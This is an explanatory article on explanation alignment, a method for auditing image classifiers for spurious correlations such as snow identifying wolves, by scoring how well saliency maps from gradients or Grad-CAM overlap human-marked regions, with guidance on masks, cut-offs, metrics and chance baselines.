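# Explanation alignment: finding a model's biases without naming the biased feature in advance

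## How a model can be right for the wrong reason

Explanation alignment estimates how often a machine-learning model bases its decisions on the parts of an input that a person would say it should use. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2024) introduced it as a number to report beside accuracy, which measures only how often the model's answers are right. The main reason to measure it is to find bias. An accurate model with a low score may well be relying on something unrelated to the task, and the person running the test doesn't need to have guessed what it is.

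### Snow and wolves

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. An image classifier is a program that takes the colour values of a picture's pixels and outputs a label such as "wolf" or "husky". Developers collect labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs mostly match the labels, so nobody writes the rules by hand. To estimate how the model will do on new pictures, developers usually split their collection at random before training. They train on one part (the training set) and measure accuracy, the share of correct labels, on the other (the test set).

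*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation technique LIME, describes a small experiment that deliberately produced a bad classifier of wolves and huskies. The experimenters hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the trained model output "wolf" if there was snow or a light background near the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

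A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and a label that holds in the data but has no proper connection with the task, such as the link between snow and the label "wolf". Snow predicted the label perfectly in those 20 photographs, and a procedure that rewards correct labels does not steer a model away from it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under different conditions. The paper also concedes that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging, though people often have clear expectations. Few people would defend the use of snow to identify wolves, but other cases are harder, and someone has to judge which connections are proper.

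### Why test accuracy doesn't catch it

Suppose a collection of photographs is half wolves and half huskies, and 95% of the wolves stand in snow while 95% of the huskies don't. A random split gives the training and test sets roughly the same proportions, so a model that only detects snow will score about 95% on the test set. A model that recognises muzzles and ears might also score 95%, with different mistakes, and a developer who has only the accuracy figures can't tell which model is which. On photographs where half the wolves and half the huskies stand in snow, the snow detector's accuracy drops to 50%, no better than chance, while the other model's stays about the same.

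Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with simple images of stars and moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those images: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. A test set with the same arrangement can't show which rule a network learned, however large the set is. The network they trained had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes around.

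Test accuracy can even favour the worse model. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes two classifiers trained to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The first was trained on the original posts, which contained giveaways such as header details and author names. The second was trained on a version from which the experimenters had removed many of these giveaways. The first classifier scored higher on test posts from the same newsgroups, 94.0% to 88.6%, but lower on a new set of 819 web pages about each subject, 57.3% to 69.0%.

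The cases with the most at stake come from medicine. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on chest X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The model had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, the hospital alone gave a decent prediction. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for detecting such problems in medical images, cites models that used chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Drains are a treatment for pneumothorax, so such a model partly recognises patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. *RoentMod*, a system that edits chest X-rays to expose such shortcuts, also lists pacemakers and tubes, along with the patient's age and sex, which models can estimate from the image.

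The problem persists in newer models trained on more data, including vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in text. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested one on images that kept an object's usual surroundings but not the object. The model reported the missing object in 56% to 65% of cases, depending on how the experimenters had made the images. The images were meant to provoke the error, so these figures don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use, but they show that background alone is often enough to produce the answer.

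### Naming what is wrong, or naming what is right

The obvious remedy is to test the model on data where the spurious correlation doesn't hold. Someone has to know about the correlation first.

A subgroup audit applies this principle by comparing a model's accuracy or error rates across groups that differ in a named variable, such as sex, skin type or, for the wolves, the presence of snow. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why this is useful with a system that is right about all 90 people in one group and wrong about all 10 in another, yet has an overall accuracy of 90%. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of this kind, tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. Error rates ran as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In the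 invented wolf collection, 25 of the 500 huskies stand in snow, and the snow detector gets all 25 wrong. A subgroup audit would find this error only if somebody had thought of snow and labelled the photographs for it.

The other route starts from how the model uses each picture. A saliency method scores each part of an input by its importance to the model's decision. The scores for one input make up a saliency map, usually shown as a heatmap over the image. For the snow detector, an accurate map would be bright on the ground and dark on the animal.

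*Why Should I Trust You?* tested explanations of this kind on 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. The students first saw ten of the wolf classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, without explanations. Ten students said they trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw which regions of each image had driven the prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small, and snow is a very easy spurious correlation to spot. The students also had only ten images to examine, while a typical test set has thousands. An analyst who inspects only a few heatmaps can easily pick unrepresentative ones, so a score for the whole set is attractive.

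Explanation alignment supplies that score, and it requires someone to specify what the model should rely on, rather than what might be wrong, as a subgroup audit does. A list of things that might be wrong has no obvious end, and could include snow, fences, collars, camera type or a photographer's watermark. *SPELUNKA* (2026), a framework for finding unexpected associations in vision-language models, starts from the same difficulty, that nobody knows in advance all the biases a model has absorbed. The list of what the model should rely on can be very short. For wolves and huskies it is "the animal", and somebody may already have drawn boxes around the animals for another purpose. The drawback is that a person must commit to an answer about what should matter, and reasonable people could mark different parts of the face when the question is whether someone is smiling.

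### How the method developed

The parts of explanation alignment are older than the name. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the Pointing Game, which tests saliency methods by checking whether the most salient point in an image lies on the object in question. With the same classifier, their own method pointed correctly 85.1% of the time on a standard collection of photographs, and an older method 72.8%. They noted that the game does not measure whether the classifier's answers are right. They also reported a typical failure in which they asked for a sink and the map pointed at the tap, because sinks and taps often appear together. They counted this as an error in the map, but it could equally be evidence that the classifier recognises sinks by their taps, and explanation alignment depends on interpreting misses in that second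 way.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) calls a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem. The paper introduced a training method in which a person marks the pixels that should be irrelevant and the model is penalised for being sensitive to them. One test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images, against 96% on test digits without squares. With the penalty, test accuracy returned to the level for digits without squares. But the marks in this test covered the squares, so whoever drew them already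 knew that the squares were the problem.

*Women also Snowboard* (2018) used the Pointing Game to compare captioning models, which write a sentence about a photograph. The worry was that these models inferred a person's gender from the surroundings. The researchers checked whether the most salient point for the word "man" or "woman" fell on the person, across a balanced set of 1,000 images. On the pictures of men, under one of the two saliency methods they tried, an ordinary model scored 40.4% and a model trained to avoid the bias scored 51.1%. Their error rates on gendered words across the whole set were 19.3% and 8.1%. Researchers were therefore already reporting a model's score over a whole dataset alongside its error rate in 2018, but they had named the suspected bias in advance.

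*Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022; an early version appeared as a NeurIPS demo paper in 2020) scores the whole salient area, whereas the Pointing Game uses one point. For each image, the researchers measured how much the salient region overlapped the region marked by humans, and they used the scores to sort and rank images. They combined the scores with whether the prediction was correct to describe eight recurring patterns, including both correct and wrong answers that rest on context. In one wrong answer, the model relied on snow to predict "arctic fox". The system was meant to help analysts, such as the dermatologist who tried it on skin images, decide which cases to look at.

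In the same year, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared saliency maps from 84 image classifiers with maps of the features that people had marked as important, in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. They averaged each model's agreement with people over many images and plotted it against accuracy. The best-aligned model reached 38% of the agreement that people have with one another, while the most accurate model, which labelled 85.8% of images correctly, reached 22%. They were studying whether models were becoming more like human vision, not looking for a particular model's bias, but later work used a similar calculation.

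Bang and colleagues claim too much when they write that overlap scores of this kind had "never been used to provide evaluative or comparative assessments of model alignment", because both *Women also Snowboard* and Fel and colleagues had already done something very similar. The newer part of the 2024 paper is its purpose, which is to detect spurious correlations that nobody has named yet. Bang and colleagues average the overlap between saliency and human-marked regions over an ordinary test set, report the result alongside accuracy, and treat a low score as a sign of such a correlation. They tried this on models whose training data they had deliberately biased, then surveyed 195 image classifiers to see what else affects the score. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) takes a similar approach for a newer type of network, comparing the influence of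 image patches inside and outside a box around the object.

### The steps of an audit

An audit by explanation alignment has five steps. Their order matters because the marks should be made before anyone sees the model's saliency.

1. Mark the region of every test image that ought to decide the answer. For wolves and huskies this is the animal.
2. Compute a saliency map for each of the model's decisions.
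3. Score the agreement between each map and its marked region, average the scores over the test set, and set the average beside accuracy. The snow detector would have high accuracy and a low score.
4. Investigate a low score by looking at what lies under the saliency outside the marks. The score alone leaves this open; a run of heatmaps that are bright on white ground suggests snow.
5. Confirm the suspicion by changing the suspected feature and watching the model's answers. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) does a version of this with pictures of clothing and planted shortcuts, giving a model first the object on a plain background and then the shortcut without the object. If the wolf classifier still outputs "wolf" for a snowy field with no animal in it, the auditor has a named bias and can run a subgroup audit on it.

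## Marking the part of the image that ought to matter

An audit starts by producing a mask for every test image. A mask is a grid the size of the image, with a 1 for each pixel that ought to affect the decision and a 0 for every other pixel. The rest of the audit compares the model with these masks, so a badly drawn mask can hide a bias or make an unbiased model look biased.

### Where the marks come from

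Handwritten digits are the easiest case. The images in MNIST, a standard collection, show white strokes on black, so Bang and colleagues kept every pixel above a brightness threshold. This takes little effort and follows the strokes closely, but it needs a plain background. Keeping only the strokes is also a judgement about what matters, because a 3 differs from an 8 by missing strokes, and the mask excludes the empty space where they would be.

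For a test on smiles, the same researchers used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled with traits such as hair colour and the positions of a few facial landmarks. They built a region around two of these landmarks, the corners of the mouth. The corners give the mouth's width but not its height, so someone still has to decide how much lip and chin to include.

For ordinary photographs, the marking usually comes from a bounding box, an upright rectangle around the object. ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of object, has boxes for its 50,000 validation images. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* that boxes take much less work to draw than outlines. But boxes include background, such as the snow between a standing wolf's legs. Hand-drawn outlines have faults too. According to *Learning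 from Adversity* (2026), those in COCO, another large photograph collection, are often coarse at the edges because annotators placed only a few points around each object.

For most objects, it makes little difference whether the object is marked with a box or an outline. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* compared the two on 12,419 ImageNet images, using a score equal to a model's reliance on patches outside the marks divided by its reliance on patches inside. Switching from boxes to outlines usually changed the score by less than 0.05. The exceptions were mostly diagonal or spindly objects, which fill little of their boxes.

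Very large boxes are a worse problem. In 11,221 of the ImageNet images, the box covers more than 160 of the model's 196 image patches, or over four-fifths of the area. Almost any saliency map would agree with such a box, so the researchers left these images out. Bang and colleagues kept the full validation set and found that a small network with 63% accuracy and unfocused saliency maps overlapped more with the boxes (0.13 on average) than two networks with 85% accuracy (0.05 and 0.07). They attribute this odd result to large boxes.

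Some boxes surround the wrong thing. ImageNet has a "space bar" class, whose pictures look much like those in its typewriter keyboard class. On space-bar images that one model classified correctly, the most influential patch outside the box mattered on average five times as much as the most influential patch inside, compared with 0.64 times across all correctly classified images. The model was probably relying on the rest of the keyboard, which is hardly worth reporting as a bias. Annotators also drew boxes differently for the same class. For rapeseed, one boxed a few plants and another boxed a whole field.

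The labels also need checking. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the whole validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed none. The team had expected to write reliable instructions in advance, but kept having to revise them. At first they asked annotators to mark every visible object. They stopped because some objects were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from context, so the result depended on how hard each person looked. Even after training, annotators differed on exactly where to draw a box.

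Medical experts often outline the lesion itself, which is more precise but much more expensive. Their outlines also differ. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, studied 2,394 magnified photographs of skin lesions, each with two to five outlines from a pool of 15 annotators. They measured agreement by the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. The score averaged 0.791 for benign lesions and 0.753 for malignant ones, and in 23 images the outlines didn't overlap at all.

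These figures limit how high an alignment score an audit can expect. A common measure of alignment is intersection over union (IoU), the area where two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. A Dice score D corresponds to an IoU of D/(2 − D), so 0.79 becomes about 0.65. A saliency map that matched one expert's outline perfectly would typically score only about 0.65 against another's. Because experts agree less on malignant lesions, an auditor who compared a model's alignment on malignant and benign lesions could find a gap caused by the outlines rather than the model.

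Averaging over thousands of images removes random annotation errors but not systematic ones. *Decoupled Single-Mask Annotation Noise Detection via Cross-Sectional Patch Self-Consistency* (2026) found systematic errors in blood-vessel masks, where they varied with the vessel's direction, size and brightness. Most auditors can't detect such errors because they have only one mask per image. In *IMA++* (2025), the larger collection that the skin-lesion images come from, about five in six images have a single mask.

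Boxes around medical findings take less work to draw than outlines, but are often much larger than the finding. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), which uses boxes in training, sensibly merges several boxes for the same abnormality into one region and compares the saliency for each abnormality only with that abnormality's own boxes. It skips images without the abnormality, which have no boxes, but an auditor has to decide how to treat them. If a model correctly answers "no collapsed lung", it should arguably have used the whole of both lungs, because a doctor would look everywhere before ruling it out. But an outline of the lungs may also include a chest drain, one of the biasing features that can lie inside a marked region.

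In text, the equivalent of a mask is a set of marked words. In the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, a reader would mark the argument and leave out the header. The typical error is marking too much or too little, since a word's meaning depends on its neighbours and two careful readers may underline different amounts of a sentence. In specialist fields, the main difficulty is the amount of expert time needed. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that needed seven physicians to annotate 18 explanations of diagnoses of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *T-FIX* instead consults experts once about the whole task. Ten experts agreed on lists of criteria for seven tasks, starting from drafts by an AI research tool. One criterion for sepsis is age over 65. A language model then checks written explanations against the list. This check can't replace a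 saliency map, because what a model writes about its decision may differ from what drove it, but the lists are a good example of deciding what should matter before looking at any particular answer.

The last source is another model. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) can outline objects in almost any picture with very little effort, but it doesn't identify which object the label refers to. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that SAM's masks were often irrelevant, fragmented or nearly empty. In one picture of dogs, the mask mostly covered the surroundings. *Boxes2Pixels* (2026) reports that SAM can miss thin or faint parts of industrial defects even when it starts from a box around the defect.

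Hong and colleagues also measured how poor masks affect training. They trained classifiers to keep their saliency inside a mask and compared several kinds of mask on four collections of everyday photographs. SAM masks gave lower accuracy than no masks on all four, by 0.1 to 2.7 percentage points. (The paper's text describes this as an improvement, but its accuracy figures show a drop.) Masks based on each pixel's brightness, which is unrelated to the object, gave higher accuracy than SAM masks on all four. Two of the drops with SAM masks are tiny, and an audit doesn't retrain the model. But an audit relies on the mask alone to define what is right, so a mask of the lawn instead of the dog would favor a model that relied on the lawn.

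Hong and colleagues did better with a second network that learned to draw the masks. This method is unsuitable for an audit because the second network learns to mark whatever region makes the classifier confident, and for the snow detector that region is the snow.

### A theory of the task

The method depends on prior knowledge of the task. To make good masks, an auditor needs a view about which parts of the picture are evidence for the label, but does not need to suspect snow, hair colour or hospital tokens.

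In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal, for example because a third factor drives both variables. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found that very few used this definition. Researchers instead objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, would fail on new data, wouldn't be used by a person, or were harmful. All four objections apply to the pneumonia detector that relied on a metal token, but they don't always apply together. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because the moon affects both. Neither causes the other, but the link is stable and would be useful for predicting tides.

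A rough causal test for many pictures is to imagine changing the thing the label names, while leaving the rest of the scene alone, and mark whatever changes. If a wolf replaces the husky, the muzzle, ears and coat change, but the snow stays. If a person stops smiling, the mouth, the cheeks and the skin around the eyes change, but the hair doesn't. Snow and hair colour are at most correlated with the label. The same is true of the tap that often accompanies a sink, because a sink doesn't need a tap to be a sink.

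The test doesn't settle every case. A chest drain passes it, in a sense, because a patient with healthy lungs wouldn't have one. An auditor should still leave the drain unmarked, because the model is meant to find patients who haven't been diagnosed yet. The test is also too strict for very small objects. When a ping-pong ball takes up only one patch of a picture, people also rely on the table and the players to recognise it. An auditor can drop such pictures or accept the surroundings as proper evidence, but should decide which before running the audit.

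### Three smile classifiers and five face regions

Several regions of the face could reasonably be marked as the part that ought to matter for detecting a smile. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of the same network to detect smiles, using CelebA portraits in which hair colour had no link with smiling. All three reached 92% or 93% accuracy. The researchers computed saliency maps with Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap, and compared them with outlines of five parts of the face. The table gives the Pointing Game score for each region, as a share of the images.

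| Model | Accuracy | Mouth | Nose | Eyes | Hair | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 2.4% | 0.2% | over 99.9% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 1.3% | 0.2% | over 99.9% |

Model A mostly relies on the mouth, B on the nose and the area around it, and C on both. B's reliance on the nose isn't obviously a mistake, because a smile widens the nostrils and deepens the folds beside the nose. A map as coarse as Grad-CAM's could easily peak on the nose when the evidence is in those folds.

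If an auditor had marked only the mouth, B would have scored 0.2%, practically the same as the zero scored by a smile classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased towards hair colour. So marking too narrow a region raises a false alarm, and the score can't distinguish a model with an unusual but legitimate method from one that ignores the expression altogether.

The skin column shows the opposite mistake. All three models score over 99% because the skin region includes the narrower facial regions, so a point on the mouth or nose also counts as skin. The score confirms that the models look at the face, but it can't be used to tell them apart. A model that judged smiles by complexion or wrinkles would score just as high.

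With IoU, a wide region causes a different problem by lowering the score even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose the salient area is 400 pixels, all inside a marked region of 1,000. The IoU is 400/1,000, or 0.4. If the auditor draws the region four times as large, the IoU falls to 0.1. In the smile experiment, the choice of region reversed the ranking. Measured against the mouth, the IoU was 0.31 for A, 0.15 for C and 0.02 for B. Measured against the skin, it was 0.24 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.13 for A.

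Rao and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained networks to keep their saliency inside boxes, then enlarged the boxes by up to 50%. The larger boxes made almost no difference when training rewarded the share of saliency inside the box, but results got markedly worse when it rewarded filling the box evenly. IoU also rewards filling the region, so it needs accurate outlines. The Pointing Game works with loose outlines, but it becomes too easy to pass as the region grows.

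When several regions are valid, it is best to score each one separately, as Bang and colleagues did, and also to score their union. For smiles, the union might be the mouth, cheeks and eyes, plus the nose and its folds if the auditor accepts the argument above. A model that misses the union is worth investigating. The separate scores show which regions each model relies on, and this can affect which one to use. For example, B may be a better choice than A if many people on camera will wear face masks.

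An auditor must not try several regions and report the one with the best score, because every one of these models would pass if skin were among the regions.

### Choosing and recording a region

The following rules apply before anyone computes a saliency map.

- Write down in a sentence or two what in the image makes the label true, and what the model is for. Ask someone who does the task professionally to correct it.
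- Mark a few dozen images as a trial, revise the instructions, and then fix them. Volkov and colleagues' experience suggests that the first version will be wrong.
- Decide what to do with images that have no object to mark, several objects, a wrong label or a region that fills most of the frame. If they are to be left out, say how many there are.
- Have two people mark the same sample independently. Their agreement is a realistic ceiling for the model's IoU, and it's worth calculating separately for each class.
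- Where opinions differ on how far the region extends, draw a narrow and a wide version and commit to reporting both.
- Check machine-made masks by eye, and don't use any that depend on the audited model. For *Boxes2Pixels*, people outlined the test images by hand and left the machine-made masks for training, a sensible division for an audit too, since it needs only the test set.
- Keep a record with the masks. *MS-DKC* (2026), a proposal for documenting medical image collections, suggests noting how much annotators differ, where boundaries are uncertain and how reliable the marks are on small structures. An auditor should add who made the marks and with what tool, the average share of the image they cover, and the date, so that others can see that the region came before the scores.

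## Computing saliency and scoring its overlap with the marked region

Once each test image has a mask, the auditor computes a saliency map for the image and measures how well the map agrees with the mask. Bang and colleagues used two saliency methods, plain gradients and Grad-CAM. Both start from the class scores that a model computes before converting them into probabilities. An auditor should use the score of the class that the model predicted, even if the prediction was wrong, because the aim is to find out what drove it.

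### Plain gradients

The gradient method measures how much the class score would change if one pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explain it with a linear model, whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If the score for "wolf" is 0.3x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₃, then a small change to the second pixel has the largest effect, and the saliency map consists of the absolute values of the weights, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any one image it behaves much like a linear model whose weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels.

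1. Run the image through the model and take the score of the chosen class.
2. Calculate the derivative of that score with respect to every colour value of every pixel. This takes one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses.
3. Drop the minus signs, so that a pixel counts as important whether brightening it raises or lowers the score.
4. Combine the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one number. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest of the three, while Bang and colleagues add them up before they compute IoU.

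The map has one value for every pixel and usually looks speckled, with isolated bright points.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces smoother and much coarser maps. It was designed for convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because filters there tend to respond to whole parts of objects and the feature maps still show where those parts are.

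For each feature map, the method averages the derivatives of the class score over all positions in the grid. The average is that feature map's weight. The method then multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds them up and replaces negative totals with zero:

saliency at a position = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Here A₁ is the first filter's response at that position and α₁ is its weight. Replacing negative totals with zero removes the positions that count against the class.

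Suppose the wolf classifier from the first section had only two filters, one for fur and one for snow, and a two-by-two grid. The fur filter responds with 4 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. The snow filter responds with 0 and 0 in the top row and 3 and 5 in the bottom row. Since this model mostly relies on snow, let the weights be 0.1 for fur and 0.6 for snow. The saliency is then 0.4 and 0 in the top row and 1.9 and 3.0 in the bottom row. The fur filter responds strongly at the top left, but the map is dim there because fur has little effect on the score.

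Real grids are only a little larger. Selvaraju and colleagues used one with 14 rows and 14 columns, so in an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the image by blending neighbouring cells. If the marked region is only a cell or two wide, the peak can easily land just outside it.

### Methods for transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and pass information between them. Plain gradients can be computed for these models, but Bang and colleagues found that the maps often consisted of rectangular blocks. They ran Grad-CAM only on models with convolutional layers, and they recommend saliency methods designed for transformers when testing those models.

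Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, used one such method, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. It works backwards from the class score, dividing it among the parts of each layer in turn until every part of the image has a share. They used another version for Mamba, a family of networks that processes image patches as a sequence. That version also gives negative values to evidence against the class. They set these values to zero because they were comparing the maps with records of where people looked, which can't be negative.

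Vision-language models need another approach because they output sentences. *GLIMPSE* (2025) computes one saliency map for a whole free-form answer. The paper tests this method on a 32-billion-parameter model, using questions about pictures for which at least three people had each made a heatmap of the relevant areas.

### From a map to a region

To compute IoU, the auditor has to turn the map into a region by keeping only the pixels above a chosen cut-off. For plain gradients, Bang and colleagues set the cut-off at one standard deviation above the map's mean. Using the mean itself produced broad, unfocused regions, and using two standard deviations above it sometimes produced regions too small to score usefully. For Grad-CAM, they used a fixed cut-off of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average saliency in these maps ranged from almost 0 to almost 1 depending on the model. If the average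 is 0.9, a cut-off one standard deviation above it may exceed the maximum and leave no region.

The cut-off for counting a pixel as salient limits how high the IoU can be, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the gradient values follow an exponential distribution, a common pattern with many small values and a few large ones. Then 37% of pixels lie above the mean, 14% lie more than one standard deviation above it and 5% lie more than two. If the marked region fills half the image, the one-standard-deviation cut-off can't give an IoU above about 0.27, even if every salient pixel is inside the marks. Low IoU scores are therefore normal with gradients.

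Other researchers have used very different cut-offs. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the map's maximum because they wanted to draw boxes around whole objects. Simonyan and colleagues had the same aim, but started from the top 5% of pixels and used colour to extend the region. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) found that 45% of the maximum worked well on one radar image. At 30% the box included too much background, and at higher values it covered only part of the object. But the best of three cut-offs varied from image to image, so any fixed value did badly on some.

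Boggust and colleagues also tried keeping a fixed share of the pixels, such as the most salient quarter. This makes the salient region the same size in every image, so an image with a large marked region gets a low IoU whatever the model does. They recommend this method only when the marked regions are similar in size.

A fixed cut-off can even create spurious differences between scores. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) re-examined five methods for finding objects with a classifier's saliency map, whose developers had reported large gains over CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. Some of the newer methods spread the saliency more widely, which produced better boxes at the usual cut-off of about 20%. When Choe and colleagues gave every method its own best cut-off and the same tuning data, the largest average gain over CAM was 0.2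 percentage points. In an audit, two models could likewise use the same part of the picture but get different IoU scores because one model's saliency maps are more sharply peaked.

For an audit, it's safer to fix the cut-off in advance than to choose the best one for each model. Choosing the best one requires the marked regions and gives each model its highest possible score. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that tuning on the true boxes overstates performance. After fixing the cut-off, the auditor can repeat the calculation with a stricter and a looser one to see whether the conclusion changes.

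### Measuring the agreement

Let H be the set of human-marked pixels in an image and S the set of salient pixels. Vertical bars stand for the number of pixels in a set, H ∩ S is the set of pixels in both regions, and H ∪ S is the set of pixels in at least one. Boggust and colleagues define three measures:

- IoU = |H ∩ S| / |H ∪ S|
- Ground-truth coverage = |H ∩ S| / |H|, the share of the marked region that is salient
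- Saliency coverage = |H ∩ S| / |S|, the share of the salient region that is marked

For example, an image of 100 pixels might have 20 marked pixels and 10 salient ones, with 8 in both regions. Together the regions cover 20 + 10 − 8 = 22 pixels, so the IoU is 8/22, or 0.36. Ground-truth coverage is 8/20, or 0.40, and saliency coverage is 8/10, or 0.80. The table compares this image with three others of the same size.

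| Saliency map | Marked | Salient | Shared | IoU | Ground-truth coverage | Saliency coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, mostly on the object | 20 | 10 | 8 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Broad, covering object and background | 20 | 55 | 20 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Small, wholly inside a large region | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Small, entirely on the background | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

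The first two maps have the same IoU, but the second has most of its salient area on the background. The third has the lowest IoU of the three that touch the object, although all its salient pixels are inside the mask. The large mask lowers its score, as in the previous section. A model that recognises wolves by their ears alone will therefore have a low IoU if the mask covers the whole wolf. Saliency coverage is the more useful measure for finding spurious correlations, because it falls only when salient pixels lie outside the mask. It's worth reporting alongside IoU, which Bang and colleagues didn't do.

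The Pointing Game needs no cut-off, because its score depends only on whether the most salient pixel falls inside the marked region. An image scores 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. In the original version, Zhang and colleagues enlarged each marked region by a margin of 15 pixels, because some of the maps they tested were only seven cells across. Bang and colleagues' formula has no margin, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Relying on one pixel is a drawback in speckled gradient maps, where a stray bright point can turn a hit into a miss.

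Explanation alignment is the average of one of these measures over the dataset. If Aᵢ is the score for image i and there are N images, then

explanation alignment = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N) / N

In the Pointing Game, a model's average score is the percentage of images in which the saliency peak falls inside the marked region. This average can hide differences between classes. If huskies and wolves are equally common, a model that scores 90% on huskies and 0% on wolves gets the same 45% average as one that scores 45% on both. Zhang and colleagues calculated a score for each object class and averaged those scores, which stops common classes from dominating. That average can still hide differences between classes, so an auditor should also report each class's score.

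Grad-CAM removes negative values, so it can produce a map that is zero everywhere. Such a map has no peak, but software will usually return the first pixel, in the top left corner, as the peak. An auditor should decide in advance to count these images separately.

### The chance level

If a saliency map is unrelated to the image and its peak is equally likely to fall on any pixel, the peak hits the marked region with probability h/n, where h of the image's n pixels are marked. The chance level of the Pointing Game over a dataset is the average of h/n across its images. It is 3% when mouths fill 3% of each portrait, and 60% when boxes fill 60% of each photograph.

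The same reasoning works for regions. If s pixels chosen at random are salient, the expected overlap is s × h/n. Dividing by s gives a chance level of h/n for saliency coverage, and dividing by h gives s/n for ground-truth coverage. For IoU it is roughly

(sh/n) / (s + h − sh/n)

In the worked example, a random map would share two pixels with the marks on average, so its IoU would be about 2/28, or 0.07. The observed IoU of 0.36 is about five times as high.

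Random points are often too easy to beat, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Zhang and colleagues calculated the score for always pointing at the centre of the picture. It was 69.5% on one standard collection, PASCAL VOC, and 27.7% on another, COCO, whose scenes are more crowded. Plain gradients from the same type of network scored 76.0% and 37.1%. One way to adjust for this is to divide the gain over the baseline by the largest gain possible:

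(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This gives 0.21 for PASCAL VOC and 0.13 for COCO, so the 76% is mostly due to the position of the objects. On PASCAL VOC, layer-wise relevance propagation with one network scored 68.1%, slightly worse than pointing at the centre.

Choe and colleagues ran a similar check on ImageNet. They replaced the saliency map with a round blob in the middle of every picture, and the box around it overlapped the true box with an IoU of at least 0.5 in 52.5% of images. Real CAM maps reached 63.5% on average. The blob's result also implies a baseline for the Pointing Game, since always pointing at the centre should hit the object in at least about 52.5% of ImageNet images. A true box that doesn't contain the centre of the picture lies entirely to one side of it, so it can cover at most half of a centred box and its IoU with that box can't exceed 0.5.

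A more general baseline scores each saliency map against the mask of a different, randomly chosen image. Shuffling the pairs keeps the typical position and size of the salient and marked regions and removes only the link between them. But this baseline fails when the marked region is always in the same place, as the mouth is in closely cropped portraits. Even a perfect model would then score about the same on shuffled pairs as on real ones, so the fraction of the image that the region covers is the better baseline.

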